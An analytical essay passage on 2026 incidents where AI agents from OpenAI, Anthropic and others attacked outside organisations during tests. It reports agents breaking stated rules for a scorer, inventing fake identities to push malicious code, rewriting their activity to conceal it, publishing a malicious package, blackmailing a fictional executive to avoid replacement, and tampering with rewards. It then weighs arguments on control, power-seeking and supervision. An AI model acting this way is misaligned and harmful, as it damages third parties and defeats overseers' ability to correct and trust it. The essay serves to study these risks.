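In *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responds to the claim that the AI was only doing what it was told. He first sets out the points in OpenAI's favour, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking. He then argues that obedience of this kind is how misalignment "was always going to work". In the standard thought experiment, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible follows the instruction to the letter and turns the whole world into paperclips. Alexander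 expects training that rewards success at tasks to produce milder versions of the same behaviour.

Alexander assumed that OpenAI hadn't thought to forbid attacks on other companies. That may be right, but the August reports, published after Alexander wrote, show that OpenAI's instructions restricted agents to one method and that many agents wrote that they were breaking the rules. This strengthens Alexander's argument. The reports also complicate it, because agents gave up their own chance of a good score for the group, while a paperclip maximiser wouldn't give up its own paperclips to help a neighbour make some. The agents had adopted goals from one another, which the thought experiment doesn't cover and which may be harder to predict.

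Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew the most alarming conclusion, speaking for herself. Six months earlier, publicly known cheating had typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening a forbidden answer file. Cotra felt that the July attack was more than half of the way from there to a full AI takeover. The next step would be for agents to run secretly inside an AI company and interfere with the systems meant to find them, which Cotra thought they would probably be able to do in another six months.

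"More than half of the way" is an impression, since nobody knows the full distance. The comparison behind it is sounder, because the July agents cooperated in far larger numbers and for much longer than agents in earlier known cases. But they were still far from independent. *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that the models never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers, even though they acted on the internet. OpenAI could cut off their computing power once it knew what was happening.

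The attack therefore counts as a loss of control only in the looser sense. OpenAI could switch the models off, but it didn't know about the attack and had no quick way to act on it.

### Can both sides be right?

Kapoor and Narayanan try to combine the two readings. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions, and they think known control methods would have prevented the attack. But they reject the idea that companies only have to apply 30-year-old security practices to a new kind of software, because agents will keep getting better at finding ways out and containment methods will have to improve as well. They want more research on control, tools that make its results easy to use, and standards for organising companies so that staff use those tools.

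They also disagree with safety researchers who treat any rogue agent as inherently catastrophic. They think society should identify what such an agent could do and defend against each threat, starting with cyberattacks because agents can carry them out entirely by themselves. Biological and military risks need separate defences.

This account fits the July evidence better than either of the simpler ones, but each side still has a good reply to the other. Those who blame OpenAI can say that a tendency to cheat does no damage until somebody gives the agent a way to act on it. Behind an air gap, the same 700 agents would have produced strange test results but harmed no one. Other industries safely handle materials they can't make harmless, and when a chemical leaks because a plant left a valve open, people blame the plant. They can add that OpenAI chose the training that produced the tendency,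 so the company is responsible for that too.

Those who fear the systems can answer that an air gap works for a test but not for most of the work people want agents to do. An agent that books travel or repairs a company's website has to be online with real credentials, so its operator has to rely partly on the agent's own restraint. In July, most of the agents on the message board abandoned their restraint once others had. OpenAI can reply that its products run with protections the test lacked, but those protections have to hold against agents that found several previously unknown flaws within days.

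The two sides also interpret the agents' openness differently. The agents planned the attack in writing, on a message board that OpenAI could have read, and seldom considered how to hide from people. Kapoor and Narayanan see this as support for their "continuity hypothesis" that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while agents are still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they do. Cotra points out that the agents were trying to get past a scorer, so their failure to hide from people is little evidence of how well they could.

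The record from May to July supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that warnings come early. The first agent left its note in Artifactory almost two months before the attack, and an internal team had noticed the behaviour by the end of May. But an early warning helps only if people act on it, and OpenAI let the agents run for most of the six weeks between that first sighting and the break-in.

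## Do AI systems act against instructions in other hands too?

OpenAI trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face and also ran their test carelessly, so that attack alone can't show whether the problem was specific to one company. By the end of July, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also found agents attacking outsiders during their own tests. AISI tests models that companies have built, so it operates models it didn't develop. In September, researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to two episodes from the spring that apparently involved no hacking test.

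Many of these agents broke no explicit rule but did things their operators had not intended or thought to forbid. That makes them misaligned, but a clearer instruction might have stopped them.

### Fake identities at the AI Security Institute

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent tries to break in and find protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often the behaviour would recur.

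That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several human identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Separately, one agent left public notes offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

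The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. It concedes that several attempts failed narrowly, because an alert person, rather than a technical barrier, stopped them.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking. Nobody watched the runs live. The behaviour began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had failed to apply the detailed network controls it already used in all its other evaluations. It admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

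The prompt didn't forbid the agents from contacting outsiders or deceiving people. AISI had not thought such instructions were clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, much as unsolvable tasks preceded the attack on Hugging Face. But in other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside the task.

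### Anthropic's accidental internet connection

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and disclosed them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's longer assessment of the incidents (2026).

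All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. Claude's task in each was to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompt did not specify which systems were off limits.

Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and, in four runs, attacked a real company with the same name. Its written reasoning identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When an unreleased research model's target machine shut down on schedule, the model looked for another target and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It stopped after recognising the company's name. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after finding no way to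 abort its task.

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most worrying. The model read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a software package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public store for Python programs. So it published a malicious package under that name. This took well over a thousand actions, including attempts to get money for a phone number to register an email account. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' scanners, installed the package. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

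Supervision was weaker than at AISI. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked every route to the internet or monitored the runs as they happened, and nobody noticed the January incident until August. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. The models ran without the usual filters against hacking but still had their safety training.

### Did the models think it was a game?

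An agent that believes nothing around it is real may attack a real company by mistake. If that is what happened, the models were playing the role they had been given, and the remedy is to describe their situation to them accurately. Anthropic leaned towards this view in July, when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later regretted relying so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

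To test the explanation, Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the original records, changed their inputs and counted what they did next. It also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies rated 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

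Anthropic replayed the episode, adding stronger hints that the system was real just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on acting outside the exercise in roughly 45% of replays with or without the stronger hints. A false belief that the system wasn't real therefore can't be the whole explanation.

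The role-play objection still has some merit. When Anthropic added one line stating plainly that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. An honest and specific prompt might have prevented the incident.

A reminder of the instructions also lost its effect quickly. In replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5, at points close to its harmful actions, that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns had passed. Without a reminder it never stopped. These results suggest that an operator shouldn't count on one reminder to restrain an agent through hundreds of further actions. They don't show how long a rule given at the outset would have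 held, because the model was already well into its attack.

The research model's decision to stop looked encouraging in July, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome was apparently lucky. After a small change to the instructions allowed the model to abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

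Anthropic describes the models' faults as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", which makes them sound like people. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The replay results don't depend on the term used. The same model classified the same evidence differently depending on what had come before, and it carried on after acknowledging that the system might be real.

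The human terms do cause trouble when we ask what Mythos 5 "really" believed. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and the translations sometimes indicated that the environment was real when the model had written in its reasoning that it was simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the translations can contain fabrications. An operator deciding whether to trust the model with a task doesn't need the answer, since the replays measure its behaviour directly.

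Anthropic also found that Claude had not coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal what it did in any of the four incidents. This is only partly reassuring, because in AISI's tests the same Mythos 5 rewrote its earlier activity when a person challenged it.

### Trouble without a hacking test

AISI and Anthropic had both asked their agents to break into something, with the usual filters off, so a critic can fairly say that the prompts encouraged the misbehavior. The spring episodes involving OpenAI's agents are harder to dismiss on those grounds.

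In one of them, the agents had to retrieve information from the web under time pressure. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant them to read the internet without writing to it. The agents found they could edit DSEWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of them used it as a message board to trade answers.

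According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents started posting lists of links on a nearly abandoned website on May 24, and a human moderator noticed and cleaned up on June 2. From June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that someone was deleting their pages, they warned one another and saved backup copies. The activity stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down. That was almost three weeks after the moderator had spotted the problem. The activity resumed briefly at the start of July.

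The other target was RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the programming language Ruby. On May 12, a member of its security team reported a major attack and said new registrations were on hold. Four months later, researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. They said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 packages and tried to steal API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves. OpenAI replied that the agents' tasks were benign (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*).

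The evidence that OpenAI agents were responsible is circumstantial but fairly strong. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the similarity to the wiki case most convincing, because the packages fetched the same kind of files with similar tricks and OpenAI has confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Many packages also had "oai" in their names or author details. Their code collected public documents from British government websites, which looks like an improvised way of doing a research task. One agent labelled its own code a "malicious crawler". Nobody knows whether the attempt to steal keys succeeded.

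OpenAI was still investigating in mid-September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). OpenAI has not published the agents' instructions or an account of how closely it watched them. The researchers say the company hadn't told RubyGems that its agents were responsible. Willison points out that OpenAI either couldn't find the attack in its own records or knew about it and kept quiet, and that both would be bad.

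| Where agents overstepped | Whose models? | Did the task call for hacking? | What limits did the agents have? | Who noticed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests, July | Anthropic's and OpenAI's | Yes | No explicit ban on contacting or deceiving outsiders | AISI's general security monitoring |
| Anthropic's tests, January to July | Anthropic's | Yes | A false statement that they had no internet access, and no list of permitted systems | Anthropic, in a later search of its records |
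| German wiki, May to July | OpenAI's | No | An environment meant for reading only | The wiki's moderator |
| RubyGems, May | Probably OpenAI's | Apparently not | Unknown | RubyGems' security team |

Unsanctioned behaviour has therefore occurred in more than one company's models and in more than one operator's tests. These organisations employ some of the world's leading experts on AI risk, yet each left out a precaution it had the resources to take. Anyone who says that competent operators would avoid the harm must mean operators more competent than these experts were in practice.

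There may be more such cases. US congressman Pat Ryan said that after the attack on Hugging Face, he and a colleague asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar incidents, and that it refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). Axios reports that volunteers soon found other websites where agents had gathered.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR thought the agents were far from able to keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

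METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), the catalogue it began for the report, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly exceeded its task and tried to avoid detection or conceal its actions. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

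METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the objection that such incidents are contrived is weaker here. Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 came from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR believes most of the public cases occurred in real use.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. This may mean only that Anthropic publishes more. The total number of cases also doesn't measure how often such incidents happen, because METR kept only the most interesting of the more than 100 solutions it considered cheating in its own tests, and it can't count what companies missed or withheld. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7, the model behind seven of the public incidents, to rank the cases within each severity tier.

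### Blackmail in a fictional company

Unlike incidents, experiments can vary one condition at a time. The best known, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* from June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers as an email assistant at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

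Critics reasonably called the scenario contrived. The researchers had placed the threat and the secret side by side, left the model few milder options and, in the main version, given it a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. They acknowledged this and knew of no such blackmail in real use. Adding instructions against this kind of behaviour cut the blackmail rate in one test from 96% to 37%.

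The researchers also checked whether Claude Opus 4 was role-playing by asking it to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. One would expect the reverse if the model had just been acting out an obvious fiction.

Later models did much better on this test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail. But the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and it misbehaved somewhat more in some tests when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition. An artificial test can therefore make a model look safer than it is, not just more dangerous.

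The 2026 incidents partly weaken the objection that the 2025 result was contrived, because nobody designed AISI's ranges or a German wiki to provoke deception or rule-breaking. But the agents in those cases were trying to finish their assigned tasks. None is known to have threatened a person to avoid being replaced, so such threats have still been observed only in the laboratory.

### What training by reward can teach

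Agents may pursue a task so recklessly because training rewarded them for high scores, including scores they got by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a direct test in which researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations afterwards, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

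The researchers had selected the 80 environments for their flaws, so the training was much more flawed than a normal model's, but the kinds of flaws were ordinary. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to its incidents, though it has found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. If Anthropic is right, people are partly to blame, but an operator such as AISI could not have repaired a model that Anthropic had trained.

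It is normally hard to tell whether a model is trying to get reward or to help, because a helpful answer usually gets a high score. An experimenter could separate the two by teaching a model, for example, that its grader favours long answers and its users prefer short ones. The length of its answers would then indicate whom it is trying to please.

In Anthropic's simulations, a model trained on flawed environments was willing to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building biological weapons, which no developer would want. Another language model simulated the results of all the model's actions, so the test is weaker evidence of how it would behave with real systems.

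Training can also reduce such behavior. Anthropic found evidence that adding training environments designed to teach alignment can substantially reduce cheating and reward-seeking. It also simulated parts of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic attributes at least some of the improvement to better training environments. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the role-play objection applies more strongly to this test than to the original incident.

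A good result on a developer's own tests is also weak evidence about situations the developer didn't think to test. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, and Anthropic had never tried the model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

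## Would more capable systems be dangerous even in careful hands?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI could each have prevented their agents' attacks on outsiders with precautions they already knew about. That doesn't show how a careful operator would fare with much more capable systems. The case for expecting serious harm even then is older than today's AI, and it has four premises:

1. Training rewards measured success, which can differ from what people meant.
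2. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help a system achieve many different goals.
3. As systems become more capable, people find it harder to notice and reverse their mistakes.
4. Competition pushes operators to give systems more autonomy.

If all four are true, a system could pursue an outcome nobody intended, gain the means to bring it about, and do great damage before its operator understood what was happening.

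Experiments and incidents strongly support the premise about training. Agents have also sought resources on a small scale, and some operators have cut back on checking. The claims that even careful supervision will fail to keep up with AI systems, or that they would seek enough power to overcome humanity, are mostly extrapolation.

### Does training produce dangerous goals?

Developers can only reward what they can measure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment that rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. The agent put a bucket over its head, which hid the tomatoes, and stopped watering them.

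Even a sensible reward can teach the wrong goal. In another experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Nobody could have spotted the problem while keys were scarce, because an agent whose goal was to collect keys would have behaved much like one whose goal was to open chests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this idea furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners with almost no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems similarly odd preferences that match the developer's wishes until the systems have new options.

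Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts they would be large enough to be dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care so little about people, or so much about something else, that it would sacrifice them. Thorstad argues that language models understand too much about human values for this to be likely. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and explained why.

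The attack on Hugging Face weakens this reply, because many of the agents wrote that their actions were out of bounds and took them anyway. A model can evidently describe what people want without doing it. Thorstad's point about size still holds, because breaking into a company to improve their chances on a test is far less extreme than being willing to sacrifice humanity, and a few of the agents refused or observed some limits.

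### Would a capable system seek power?

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep anyone from changing their goals. He expected these tendencies, with some exceptions, even in systems built for very different purposes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". For example, an AI that makes paperclips has no reason to value survival for its own sake, but it will make fewer paperclips if someone switches it off. In the version of this thought experiment in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, getting rid of people removes the risk that they will switch it off.

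In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that most possible goals favour keeping options open. In a much simplified version of their argument, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, the best one requires staying on in nine cases out of ten. With 99 other outcomes, that rises to 99 cases out of 100.

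Developers don't pick goals at random, however. They train models to stop when told to, and whether that works is a question about training which the mathematics can't answer. Thorstad adds that the whole argument depends on running together three claims of very different strength:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

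Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of Thorstad's goals. It doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and most of those who don't have reasons besides the fact that they would fail.

The incidents of 2026 support the claim that agents will pursue some power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected other people's credentials because these were useful for what they were trying to do.

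The evidence on avoiding shutdown is weaker. Models have blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, but only in a laboratory. In July, one agent agreed to end its run early for the benefit of the others. Omohundro's theory is partly consistent with that agent's choice. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that losing one copy of a system matters less when many copies are running. But it also predicts that each copy will usually still try to preserve itself, because it can't be as sure of the others' commitment to the goal as of its own, and the agent in July apparently didn't try to.

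Thorstad's criticism is strongest against predictions of human extinction, but serious harm requires much less than extinction does. An agent that was not trying to rule the world could still shut down a hospital's computers because it needed one of them, and careful operators would want to know whether they could prevent that.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they deny that this will give AI power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors were thousands of years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, which makes the people who use it more powerful.

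On this view, loss of control takes two steps. Capable systems must first acquire power and then use it against people's interests. Those who fear superintelligence, AI far more intelligent than people, tend to think the first step can't be stopped, so they work on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing the first.

They think it will help, among other things, that organisations adopt technology slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked before they saw much benefit. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to find problems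 before they trust it with anything important.

Operators also have a commercial reason to keep control, since a system that makes expensive mistakes is bad for business. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and did well, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Finally, engineers have many ways to limit a machine without fully understanding it. They can give it only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, and add circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a threshold.

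Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people would stop a machine before it could pursue its instructions to a disastrous extreme. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and the manufacturer would redesign it, so it would never get as far as running a factory. Noema published a similar argument that a rogue AI would face many physical limits, and that researchers would have several natural checkpoints at which to reduce the risk. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* counts this appeal to checkpoints among three of sceptics' common arguments.

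Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that further research could establish this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. Unlike the asteroid's path, though, the danger from AI depends partly on what developers build and how operators use it, so no measurement taken today could settle it for good. A speculative risk can also be large enough to take seriously, which is why astronomers kept measuring YR4 when the estimate was 2%.

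### How have the 2025 predictions held up?

Narayanan and Kapoor made several predictions that people can now compare with what has happened. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They thought good human forecasters were already close to the limit of what anyone can know in advance.

AI has since caught up with human forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that is open to people and machines and that no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In a separate comparison, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring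 2025.

Strictly speaking, the prediction still stands, because AI has not clearly beaten a team of professionals. We would expect a tie if both had reached the limit of what is predictable, but also if AI were still improving and had only just caught up. If AI pulls clearly ahead, there was more room to improve on human performance than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The evidence is thin. By 2024, AI was about as good as human experts at getting people to click a link in a phishing email, and in July 2026 an agent with several invented identities failed to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Neither result contradicts their prediction or strongly tests what the best current models could do.

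The prediction about slow adoption has held up unevenly. Hospitals were still using Epic's old sepsis model years after a better one came out, but AI developers have adopted their own tools much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take over AI research gradually. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That isn't a sudden jump, but six months is very quick compared with the 40 years electrification took.

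Armies have also been quick to adopt AI. By the first day of the war with Iran, the US military was using it to suggest targets. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who explicitly excluded military AI from their analysis, but that exclusion leaves out some of the most consequential decisions anyone makes.

Slow adoption also doesn't protect against someone who doesn't have to wait for it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of changing an organisation. They are writing about human attackers, but the same applies to an agent that has escaped its sandbox. The harm OpenAI's model did to Hugging Face, for example, didn't depend on Hugging Face adopting the model.

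Events have counted most against the claim that AI's risks arise mainly in deployment rather than development. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The robot that steals paperclips is taken out of use because someone sees it misbehave in a setting where little is at stake. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in a test that was supposed to be such a setting, but they had found a way onto the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The July agents weren't trained on just one score, but they went as far as breaking into another company to satisfy a scorer, and they succeeded.

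In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had been too confident about basic precautions. Their 2025 essay contains a possible explanation. They argued that market pressure did much less for safety in social media than in self-driving cars, because nobody could easily trace social media's harms back to a product. People know at once who made a car that crashes, but it took four months for anyone to publicly connect the agents that attacked RubyGems in May with OpenAI. A company has less commercial reason to prevent harm if the victims don't know whom to blame.

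### Can people just unplug it?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that people could turn off a rogue AI because AI needs huge amounts of electricity, hardware and maintenance, all of which people provide. Gyges would start to worry if someone invented an AI that could get its own power, spare parts and guarded warehouse, but thinks nobody is close to that.

As a description of 2026, this is largely right, and OpenAI did eventually switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

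But an agent that is easy to turn off can still be dangerous if it does its damage in an hour. Someone has to know it's time to turn it off, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. Turning off the agents also didn't undo the break-in.

Switching a system off may also become more disruptive as people come to rely on it. A company that let agents run its payments for ten years might no longer employ anyone who could do the work by hand. In *AI going rogue*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argue for focusing less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society. This advice is useful here because switching off the same model could be trivial in one organisation and ruinous in another.

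Self-copying is a more distant problem. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that systems would spread copies of themselves to protect against damage. If an agent put copies on computers its operator didn't control, the operator couldn't unplug them. The July agents never did this, so it remains a prediction.

Gyges would address the problem of not noticing by making people watch what they're doing, as airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants do. Gyges believes most AI companies have done this since July, and that this is why there has been no big incident since. But the essay came out in late November, four months after the attack, and nobody noticed one of Anthropic's January incidents until August. Four months without a known big incident are therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened.

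SE Gyges also argues that AI mostly does what people tell it to, that the agents that hacked into systems had been told to hack, and that smarter models are better at working out what people want. Newer Claude models did behave better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulations. But the agents that attacked RubyGems and took over a German wiki apparently had not been told to hack anything.

Capable AI may still be dangerous even if Gyges is right about rogue AI. Gyges fears the companies that build it and the governments that buy it for surveillance. In a related argument, the physicist Nielsen writes in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the raw power it would give people, including the power to create dangerous technologies more easily. Nielsen thinks many people find a rogue ASI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no threat to humanity's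 existence.

### Can supervision keep pace?

Most of these disagreements are ultimately about whether operators will be able to supervise systems much more capable than today's. If they can, they will notice misaligned behaviour early and still be able to switch the system off. Otherwise, their good intentions won't help much.

An operator who gives an agent a goal leaves it some freedom in how to pursue it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the space between the request and what the agent does. Because agents work fast and across many connected systems, a small mistake in that gap can spread before anyone sees it.

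People on both sides agree that having a person approve every step won't work for long. *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an article in Understanding AI, describes its writer's experience with a programming agent that kept asking for permission to run commands. The writer often didn't understand the commands and soon gave the agent blanket permission for many of them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect that someone who has to approve everything will either start approving steps without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor.

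Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others generalised this worry in 2024, warning that competition might force organisations to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions". *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* likewise argues that incentives and failures of coordination are likely to lead people to build dangerously powerful AI if they can.

Understanding AI answers that organisations can confine an agent to the files it needs and review the finished work before anyone uses it, rather than checking every step or checking nothing. Banks and hospitals could already be more productive if they reviewed less, but the people who sign off on decisions know how badly a serious mistake would hurt them. Review often adds little time, because carrying out a decision takes much longer than making it. If an AI designs a factory in five minutes and builders need a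 year to put it up, a week spent reviewing the design adds only about 2%.

That works much less well when the AI both plans and acts. The agent that broke into an organisation in Argentina took about 90 minutes. A defensive agent would have to respond at a similar speed, which rules out a week's review. In war, an army that reviews each target for a week may lose to one that doesn't. Competition therefore seems likely to reduce checking most where speed decides who wins.

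A reader of the Understanding AI article raised the more basic objection that a sandbox works only if the agent can't hack its way out, and that human approval works only if the agent can't talk people into approving a bad plan. OpenAI's agents have already escaped through previously unknown flaws. An air gap would hold them, but it would rule out most of the work people want agents to do. Being careful is no longer enough if operators can avoid harm only by giving up most of the benefit.

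The amount of work to supervise is growing fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. On METR's mostly software tasks, that length doubles about every 3.6 months. On its newer, harder tasks, the best public models have reached up to 27 hours. If a reviewer needs one hour to check ten hours' worth of work, checking a 27-hour task takes 2.7 hours. At METR's rate of growth, tasks would be about ten times as long a year later, and a reviewer who still had only 2.7 hours per task could check about a tenth of the work.

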